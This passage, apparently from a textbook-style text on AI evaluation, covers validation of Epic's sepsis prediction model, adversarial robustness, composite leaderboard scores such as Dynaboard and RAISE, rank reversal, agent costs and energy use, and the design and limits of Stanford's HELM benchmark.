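| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. If they had responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that developed within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since they identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

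The lower AUC can't be attributed to the move to a new hospital alone, because the researchers also changed the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after an intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

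Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases. It could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Later tests suggest that the setting mattered too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found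 that the model identified 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

In a further Michigan study of 77,000 patients, the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model probably relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the X-ray model relied on chest drains, so it looked accurate mainly when its warnings were no longer useful.

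### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported, and each hospital could adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with the new version's AUC ranging from 0.80 to 0.90.

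The differences between hospitals remained. To identify 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

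Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model cannot give reliable scores that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Even so, the new version is clearly better than the old one, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025.

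### Attacks and the cost of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. A simple image classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that all the changes add up, which moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, or 100 times as far. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to fool.

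Testers measure robustness to attack with a form of worst-case accuracy, counting a case as correct only if the model withstands every attack they try. They must also state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and can change. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for changes to the training examples that make the model fail, then train it to answer correctly despite them. Attackers often try to make language models produce harmful text, which testers usually treat as a safety issue.

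Robustness of this kind can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose one clear feature of a picture indicates the right label 90% of the time, and thousands of faint features together indicate it 99% of the time. A model that relies on the faint features will be 99% accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker who can reverse those features will make it fail almost every time. A model that uses only the clear feature will be 90% accurate with or without an attack, so gaining robustness in this example lowers ordinary accuracy by nine points.

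Real data need not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose that any two pictures with different labels differ by more than twice the largest change an attacker may make. An altered picture will then still be closer to its own class than to any other, so a rule that chose the nearest class would always be right, even under attack. Several standard image collections do have gaps this large. Adversarially trained models have still usually lost accuracy on ordinary pictures, which suggests that the training methods and the amount of data are causes. The argument proves only that an accurate and robust rule exists, and developers still have to find it.

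Sadrieh found a way to make models more robust to rewording. When a model trains on several wordings of a question, each wording produces slightly different adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, so ordinary averaging partly cancelled the adjustments. Sadrieh instead combined only the adjustments that agreed with the majority direction. In fully retrained models, this nearly halved the variation across wordings of the same question and hardly affected overall accuracy. The experiment did not involve attackers, who can search for a model's weakest point.

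### Auditing a claim of robustness

An auditor can check a claim only if it specifies the system, the acceptable behaviour and the conditions. "The sepsis model is robust" leaves out the behaviour and the conditions. A hospital could check a claim that the model will identify at least 60% of the hospital's sepsis cases before a doctor suspects sepsis, with no more than ten alerts per case.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew up requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the final list has 44 requirements, including one that practitioners added about components from outside suppliers. Nobody has yet shown that the list improves real audits. An auditor who can only query a system and observe its outputs can also establish less than one who can inspect its parameters, training data and internal test results.

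Audit results also go out of date when the model, the patients or the hospital's procedures change. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients, even after four health systems have done so.

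## Cost and the weighing of criteria: Dynaboard

Tests of fairness and robustness give developers more scores for each model. Anyone choosing between models must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a better score on another criterion or a lower cost. Dynaboard, a testing platform that Facebook AI launched in 2021, lets users make that decision by setting a weight for each criterion.

### Costs that leaderboards leave out

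Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, pointed out that most leaderboards ignore how much users pay for computers and how long they wait for answers, so the top-ranked model may be useless to them. OpenAI's GPT-3 had the best results on several tasks in 2020, but its 175 billion parameters made it too large for researchers to reproduce fully.

Economists call the benefit someone gets from a product its utility. Any gain in accuracy adds some utility for users, but a developer gains on a leaderboard only by overtaking another model. Suppose two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task and the best large model scores 92%. A small model that scored 85% would suit many users but win its developer little recognition, so few developers would build one.

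Because users have different needs, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards require developers to report each model's size, speed and energy use, and that they let each user re-rank the models or filter out those that are too large. Researchers could estimate the preferences of a group, such as game programmers, by asking how much its members would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or by observing which models they choose.

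### Dynaboard's five measures

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, describe a leaderboard of this kind for four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Developers upload the model itself, and the platform runs every model on the same data and equivalent hardware. Developers therefore can't publish only their best results, and testers can rerun old models when a new test appears. The platform records five measures:

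- Performance is accuracy or a similar score, such as F1.
- Throughput is the number of examples the model processes per second.
- Memory is the average number of gigabytes in use. The platform subtracts it from the 16 available, so that a higher figure is better.
- Fairness measures how often predictions stay the same when software swaps gendered words or replaces a name such as "James" with "Jamal".
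- Robustness measures how often they stay the same after typos and small rewordings.

A model that always gives the same answer gets full marks for fairness and robustness. In the sentiment test, a baseline that gave every text the most common label scored 100 on both, but only 36 on performance. The word swaps can also produce bad English. Facebook AI's announcement of the platform, *Dynaboard* (2021), gives the example of "this cat is his" becoming "this cat is her". Ma and colleagues acknowledged that their fairness measure might give people a false sense of fairness, but they preferred an imperfect measure to none.

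### The Dynascore

Gigabytes and percentages cannot simply be added together. The Dynascore converts every measure into points of performance, using exchange rates that the platform estimates from the models on the leaderboard. Economists call the amount of one good that a person would give up for another the marginal rate of substitution. To estimate it for memory, the platform sorts the models by performance, divides the difference in memory between each pair of neighbours by their difference in performance, and averages the results. For any measure M and models x₁, x₂ and so on, from best to worst performance:

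rate(M) = average of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |performance(xᵢ) − performance(xᵢ₊₁)|

Dynascore(x) = sum over all measures of weight(M) × M(x) / rate(M)

The rate for performance itself is 1. By default, performance has a weight of 0.5 and the other four measures have 0.125 each.

For the published sentiment results of seven models, the formula gives a rate of about 2.4 gigabytes per point of performance. Saving a gigabyte therefore adds about 0.4 points before weighting and 0.05 points after. Across the seven models, differences in memory change the Dynascore by at most 0.4 points and differences in fairness by up to 5 points, even though the two criteria have the same weight. Users who look only at the weights could easily misjudge how much each criterion affects the score.

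The rate also depends heavily on two models, RoBERTa and T5. They differ by 0.54 points of performance and 4.92 gigabytes of memory, so their rate is 9.1 gigabytes per point. RoBERTa does better than T5 on both measures, so the pair is no evidence of how much memory anyone would trade for performance. Without T5, the average would fall to about 0.7 gigabytes per point, and a saved gigabyte would be worth more than three times as much.

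Ma and colleagues say that Dynascores will change as models are added, and they describe the default rates as a starting point for users to adjust. Their method avoids a problem with z-scores, a standard alternative that measures how many standard deviations a model is from the average. T5 used so much memory that its average z-score was below a trivial baseline's on three of the four tasks.

### How weights change the winner

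With the default weights, the most accurate model, DeBERTa, came first on all four tasks. FastText, a much faster and simpler model, came last in sentiment analysis, just below the baseline that always gave the same label. Ma and colleagues then moved some of the weight from performance to throughput and memory. FastText rose to third place and came within 0.6 points of DeBERTa, although its performance score was 53 and DeBERTa's was 76. T5 dropped out of the top three.

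A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose that two models have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| Model B | 86 | 82 | 84 | 85.4 | 84.0 |

When robustness and fairness share the remaining weight equally, model A wins if accuracy gets more than two-thirds of the weight, and the models tie at exactly two-thirds. Model B wins below that, including when all three criteria are weighted equally. The test results can't determine how much weight a user should give accuracy.

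Changing the weights doesn't always change the ranking much. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run online shops, ranks seven models using three sets of weights for business results, reliability and continuity. The top four models and the last one kept their places in all three, and only the fifth and sixth, which were closely matched, swapped. Publishing such a comparison lets readers see whether a ranking depends on the weights.

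Choosing the tests for an index also weights them, because a test left out has a weight of zero. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". When it replaced several of them in October 2026, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that its developer lets others download) grew from 3 points to 12.

### How a third model can reverse the order

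Many composite scores put each criterion on a scale from 0 for the worst model in the comparison to 1 for the best. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, uses this method to combine benchmark scores. Every criterion then has the same range, but the results that count as 0 and 1 depend on which models are compared.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.45 and robustness has a weight of 0.55. Model A scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for robustness, and model B scores 80 and 65. After rescaling, A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for robustness, B scores the reverse, and B wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

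Adding a weak model, C, with 80 for accuracy and 20 for robustness widens the robustness scale from 60–65 to 20–65, so A's robustness score rises from 0 to 40/45, or 0.89. A's total becomes 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.89 = 0.94, while B's stays at 0.55. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed and C is no better than B on either criterion. Specialists call this rank reversal.

A fixed scale prevents this. *Seclens* (2026), which scores language models on finding security flaws in software, uses fixed reference values so that a model's score doesn't change when others join. But someone has to choose those values, and the choice can change the ranking. If both criteria in the example run from 0 to 100, A beats B by 73.5 to 71.8. If robustness is instead rescaled so that 50 counts as 0 and 70 as 100, B wins by 77.3 to 68.0.

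### Choosing without a total score

A tester can avoid choosing weights by reporting the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. Models A and B in the table above are both on the frontier. A model with 85 for accuracy, 75 for robustness and 82 for fairness would not be, because B is better on all three. A user who cares only about these criteria would have no reason to choose that model.

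The frontier rules out bad choices, but the user still has to choose among the rest. It also becomes less useful as criteria are added, because a model stays on the frontier if it has even a tiny advantage that no other model can match without being worse at something else.

Another option is to set minimum thresholds. A hospital that required a robustness score of at least 75 would reject model A however accurate it was. Thresholds prevent a high total from hiding one serious weakness. This is a particular concern with safety, which the Princeton team's reliability score for agents leaves out of the total. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scoring system for language models in finance, combines thresholds with a total. It rates models from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions and, for high-stakes regulated work, recommends a weighted average of at least 4 with no score below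 3. With equal weights, a model with six scores of 5 and one of 1 would average 4.4 and still fail. The drawback of thresholds is that a tiny difference in a score near the threshold can decide the result.

Testers can also treat the criteria as voters. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed replacing the average score with voting rules, which can use each model's position on each test. Working with positions removes the need to convert gigabytes into percentages, but it creates other problems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give this example from the formal logic questions in MMLU, with faster and shorter answers counted as better:

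| | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

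Averaging the positions avoids circles but allows rank reversal. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down the speed ranking, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

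The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. With at least three models and two measures, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every measure ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the measures rank those two.
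- No single measure always decides the result.

Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking in some cases, and averaging positions breaks the second condition.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real measures may follow a pattern that lets majority voting give a consistent ranking. In this pattern, the models can be arranged in a line, for instance from small to large, so that each measure has one best point on the line and models rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested, or about 41%.

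The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. A weighted average on fixed scales avoids both circles and rank reversal because it uses the size of each difference, but someone has to decide how many points of robustness are worth one point of accuracy. For a company choosing a model for one purpose, a weighted average with fixed scales and a few thresholds is probably the best of these methods, since the company can base the weights on its own costs. A public leaderboard has no single purpose, so it is better to publish the separate scores.

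### The RAISE score

RAISE (Responsible AI Scoring and Evaluation) is a recent composite that has several of these weaknesses. Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, combine 21 metrics into scores for explainability (how well people can trace a prediction to its causes), fairness, sustainability and robustness. The average of the four, with equal weights, is a model's "Responsibility Score". They tested a simple neural network called an MLP, a somewhat larger one called TabResNet and a much larger Transformer on credit, hospital and income data. All three had similar F1 scores. The results for income were:

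| | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Fairness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sustainability | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Robustness | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Responsibility Score | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

TabResNet wins because of its explainability. But the sustainability score compares each model's size, computing operations and emissions with the highest values in the study, most of which belong to the Transformer, so both smaller models get almost perfect sustainability scores. Removing the Transformer and recalculating the scale from the published figures lowers the MLP's sustainability score to 0.71 and TabResNet's to 0.15, and the MLP then wins overall by 0.77 to 0.66. The ranking reverses as it did in the example with model C, here in a score meant to help companies choose models for regulated work.

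The choice of criteria also changes the ranking. On the credit data, TabResNet scores 0.75 and the Transformer 0.64. Without sustainability, the Transformer leads by 0.77 to 0.67. The sustainability score includes two counts of arithmetic operations that give almost identical results, so computing work makes up half of it.

The Pareto frontier would help a little, because in each dataset one model is worse than another on all four responsibility scores. But with F1 added as a fifth criterion, all three models are on the frontier in every dataset, in one case because of an F1 advantage of only 0.0004. Nguyen and Do consider the four separate scores more informative than the total, and their results support this view.

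### What agents cost

Cost matters more for agents than for the small models on Dynaboard, because an agent may call a language model many times to complete one task. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots the share of tasks each agent completes against what it costs to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the leaderboard's first results, from 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000.

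The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven. The researchers drew straight lines between the points on the frontier, because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. If one agent completes 20% of tasks for $10 and another completes 40% for $50, splitting the tasks equally between them gives 30% for $30. An agent that completes 28% for $30 is then off the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

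Price and results can be weakly linked on Princeton University's live leaderboard, *HAL*. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, agents using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both completed 9.2% of tasks, but the o3 agent cost $111.11 and the o4-mini agent cost $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an agent using GPT-5 completed 42.3% of tasks for $171, and one using Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% for $1,577. Those two web-browsing agents also had different scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control software around a model), so the model alone may not explain the gap.

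Paying for a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The results also depended on how the researchers measured cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when they counted dollars and in three when they counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Prices can change quickly (o3's fell by 80% after its release), so a frontier measured in dollars may soon be out of date.

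The Princeton team has since stopped adding new models so that it can work on measuring reliability, but other organisations publish newer figures. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported costs from $0.96 to $13.04 per task for the ten highest-scoring models on its index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. The most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored lower than Claude Opus 5.5 and so was off the frontier. Extra reasoning did help on this index, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest reasoning setting. That setting cost $0.98 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 20 points higher for $0.29 more.

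Benchmark tasks may not resemble the work people give to agents. Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by how they perform for its users, measures cost in real sessions. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the best results on Arena's frontier at $1.78 per task, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.38. Later tasks in a long session cost more because the model rereads what came before. People tend to stay longer with models they like, so a simple average would make those models look more expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session.

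### Energy per query

Price is a poor guide to energy use because it also reflects profit margins and discounts, but several companies have published energy figures for their chatbots. Google Cloud estimates that the median text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, about as much as watching television for nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. According to Willison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to respond to a 100-word message.

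These numbers don't show that Google's models are the most efficient. Google reports a median, while Altman reports an average, which a few very long queries can raise. Epoch AI's estimate also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton concludes that such figures are hard to compare because companies include different equipment and kinds of query. Many developers publish no environmental figures.

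The type of task makes a larger difference than any of these choices. IntuitionLabs reports that a 2026 Microsoft study estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query and about 3.91 watt-hours for a long answer with reasoning. Agents can use far more. Willison describes a heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who estimated that he used as much energy in a day as 4,400 typical queries, or about one run of a dishwasher.

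## Seven metrics side by side: HELM

In November 2022, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM, a test suite named after the paper that introduced it, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. HELM reports seven metrics separately and lets readers decide how to weigh them, whereas Dynaboard combined its five measures into one score.

### A grid of scenarios and metrics

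HELM's results form a table with a row for each scenario, meaning a use of a language model, such as answering exam questions about anatomy or summarising news articles, and a column for each metric. Earlier test collections usually measured a model's accuracy on one set of texts and its toxicity (how often it writes hateful, violent or abusive text) on another. The Stanford researchers wanted to measure all the metrics in the same scenarios, so that trade-offs would be visible and the other criteria would not be neglected in favour of accuracy.

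The table has 112 cells, one for each pairing of 16 core scenarios with seven metrics, and the researchers filled 98. Eight of the gaps are for bias and toxicity in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model picks an answer and writes no text. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness in the two summarisation scenarios. The researchers doubted, for example, that altering the articles would give a valid measurement. Another 26 scenarios cover specific topics, including reasoning, copyright and disinformation.

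HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Before that, results combined from many papers covered 17.9% of the core scenarios for the average model, or about three of the 16. The original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common, so nobody could compare the two directly. HELM raised average coverage to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, with $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the open ones.

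Every model received the same prompts, usually with five solved examples before the question, which makes their scores comparable. But *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also shows that the choice of format can favour some models and even change which one scores higher. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Meta's OPT-175B scored 30.9% and Anthropic's model 69.6% when the answer options appeared together, as in an exam. When the models instead rated each option separately, with an adjustment for how common its wording was, OPT-175B led by 58.6% to 55.8%.

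### How the researchers chose the seven

The researchers went through the topics listed by major AI conferences and collected 32 qualities that people want from AI systems. They kept those that an outsider can measure by sending text to a model and reading its replies, along with the probabilities it assigns to them. Only seven qualified: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The other 25 require more access or knowledge than the testers had for every model:

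| What testers would also need | Examples of qualities left out |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the developer built the model | Privacy, environmental impact, participatory design |
| A model with a particular structure | Explainability, credibility of sources |
| Access to the model's inner workings | Interpretability |
| Knowledge of the system around the model | Reliability, security, transparency |
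| Knowledge of the social context | Trustworthiness, user experience, accountability |

The seven are therefore the criteria that were easiest to measure from outside, not necessarily the most important ones. The researchers made a partial exception for the energy and emissions of training, which they estimated for models whose developers had published enough information. To estimate the energy, they multiplied the number of processors by the average power of each and the hours of training, then added 10% for cooling and other overheads. For 1,000 processors drawing 0.3 kilowatts each for 30 days, this gives 237,600 kilowatt-hours.

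Limited access also narrowed the criteria that HELM kept. Its robustness metric leaves out deliberate attacks, because adapting each attempt to the model's last reply would have taken too many queries. It also leaves out shifts in population, which testers can measure only if they know something about the training data. The team could not test some models, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, because it could not get access to them.

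### How each metric works

Six of the metrics are simple to describe:

- Accuracy is the usual score for each scenario. For multiple-choice questions it is the share of correct answers, and for summaries it is the overlap in wording with a summary written by a person.
- Robustness is accuracy after software has added typos, changed capital letters or made similar small edits. The model's worst result across the versions of a question counts.
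- Fairness uses the same worst-case rule with other edits, such as rewriting a question in African American English or swapping words associated with gender or race.
- Bias is how unevenly the model's own text mentions different groups, or links them to occupations.
- Toxicity is the share of the model's texts that an automatic detector labels as toxic.
- Efficiency is mainly the time a model needs to respond. One version estimates the time on the developer's own service without delays from other users, and another estimates it on identical hardware for all models.

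In HELM, fairness means stable answers rather than the equal error rates or predictive values at issue in the COMPAS dispute. HELM also compares results between groups where a dataset identifies them. For example, OPT-175B scored 1.506 bits per byte (lower is better) when predicting tweets in White English and 2.114, about 40% worse, for tweets in African American English.

The bias metric is based on word counts. If a model's texts contain five male words, such as "his" and "father", and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each is 0.214 away from an equal split, so the bias score is 0.214. An accurate report on a women's football team could get the worst possible score, 0.5, because the metric counts any departure from equal mentions as bias.

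For toxicity, the researchers used Perspective API, a widely used tool that rates how toxic a text is. The score is the share of texts it labels toxic. In the paper's example, the tool labels one of three texts toxic, giving a score of 1/3, but that text is "son of an immigrant grocer", which few readers would find offensive. People also disagree about what is toxic, depending partly on their social group and on the context, which the tool does not take into account. The researchers knew of the tool's flaws but preferred it to newer detectors with better test scores because other people had studied its weaknesses thoroughly.

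### Calibration error

Calibration takes a little more arithmetic. The testers sort a model's answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

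Suppose a model gives 100 answers, split into only two groups for simplicity. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The first group has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. On average, the model's stated confidence is nine percentage points away from its success rate.

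A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence figures are not useful. The model in the example gets 69 of the 100 answers right. If it stated 69% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the figures would not help anyone pick out the doubtful answers. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the answers with the highest confidence. In the example, a user who kept only the 60 answers at 90% confidence would raise accuracy from 69% to 75%.

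### Which metrics rose together

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated in every scenario. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on all three, and it was more accurate than the other model in over 90% of its head-to-head comparisons.

The relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the scenario. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were also better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text, more accurate models were worse calibrated, and the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was above 0.85. Text-davinci-002 got 81.5% of the HellaSwag questions right, one of the highest scores, but its calibration error was 0.286. A developer could not have predicted one dataset's result from the other's, even though both test common sense through multiple-choice questions.

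Some models did well on bias but badly on toxicity, or the reverse. T0++, an open model, was the most toxic in head-to-head comparisons but among the three with the least gender bias. OpenAI's original GPT-3 model, davinci, was among the four most biased but was one of the less toxic. Models with better fairness scores also tended to have more gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. Fairness and gender bias metrics are both supposed to reveal unequal treatment, but a company that checked only one could choose a model that did badly on the other.

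HELM found no strong overall trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Within a family of models from one developer, larger models were more accurate and needed more compute to run, but across developers, some small models beat much larger ones.

### Whether the extra metrics are redundant

Measuring robustness and fairness may seem a waste of money if they rise and fall with accuracy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences that help to settle whether it is. Tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). HELM's robustness and fairness scores do badly on the second check because they are hard to tell apart from accuracy.

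One explanation is that good models really are good at everything. Another is that the formulas guarantee much of the agreement. Both metrics count correct answers to edited questions, and a model that cannot answer a question normally will seldom answer it after someone has added a typo. Consider three invented models:

| | Accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the edits | Robustness score |
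|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Model B | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Model C | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The robustness scores put the models in the same order as accuracy, although model A is the least stable. The middle column contains the new information, which a reader has to work out from the other two. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also attributes the correlation with accuracy partly to how the team chose to measure robustness and fairness. The fairness result surprised the researchers because earlier studies had often found that fairness and accuracy conflict. They did not think their result contradicted those studies, which had measured fairness differently.

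A strong correlation across 30 models can also hide large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia was the third most accurate at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% after the edits. OPT-175B had about the same accuracy in detecting toxic comments that mentioned Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%), but after the edits its accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3% respectively. A customer choosing a model needs to know about such cases and could not have learned about them from the accuracy column.

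The extra metrics were therefore partly redundant for ranking models, but not for checking a particular model before use. Robustness and fairness would have been easier to distinguish from accuracy if HELM had reported the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the inputs were edited.

### Coverage is not validity

Reporting more scores does not make each score more meaningful, particularly in tests of bias. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks that look for stereotypes by comparing how a model treats two nearly identical sentences. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear definition of what they measured. Some pairs expressed no meaningful stereotype, and others differed in more than one respect, so the cause of a difference in the model's behaviour was unclear. HELM did not take its main bias score from these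 benchmarks, but its fairness edits also create pairs of texts, and its word counts also depend on an assumption about what unbiased text looks like.

The problem extends beyond bias. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and warn that a weak link between a task and the quality it is meant to measure can misdirect research and leave policy without solid evidence. In their checklist, they ask benchmark developers to establish that link themselves. A suite such as HELM, which reuses existing datasets, inherits any weaknesses they have.

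HELM found that automatic scores on two news datasets, which had been standard tests of summarisation for years, largely failed to reflect differences in quality that the researchers could see. Chance also affected the results. On questions from Google searches, davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 or 0.636 depending on which five solved examples were placed before the question.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* concedes much of the objection. It calls fairness and similar qualities contested, and says of its social bias metrics that "the validity of our measures has largely not been verified". The researchers relied on quality checks by each dataset's creators, and noted that no common standard for such checks exists. They also listed what was missing, left some cells empty where they doubted the measurement, and published every prompt and reply. This openness is valuable because it lets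 others find faults, such as a harmless phrase counted as toxic. But it leaves validation to other people, and a reader who sees only the table cannot tell which columns have been well tested.

### What the successors kept

Thirteen months after HELM's release, the same group published a simpler version. In Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, the original is "conceptually elegant" and comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite tests only capabilities, and it added questions on medicine, law and translation. The team gave a different reason for each cut:

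- They dropped robustness and fairness because the simple metrics in the original correlated well with accuracy.
- They dropped calibration because many newer models no longer gave outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate it.
- They moved safety to a separate benchmark.
- They dropped a test of searching through documents because it cost too much to run.

The reason for dropping robustness and fairness is the weakest of these. It makes sense for a ranking, but leaving them out removes the figures that revealed the sudden drops on NarrativeQA and in toxicity detection. Typos still lowered the scores of leading models in the later Brittlebench tests, which suggests that the problem remained. Calibration had given the clearest new information of all the metrics, and the researchers dropped it only because they lacked the access needed to measure it.

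HELM Lite combines its results into one figure, the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model, averaged over the scenarios. This amounts to averaging each model's rank, so it allows rank reversal, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure depends on which models are compared. Their accuracy scores also partly measure formatting, since a model can lose points for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well.

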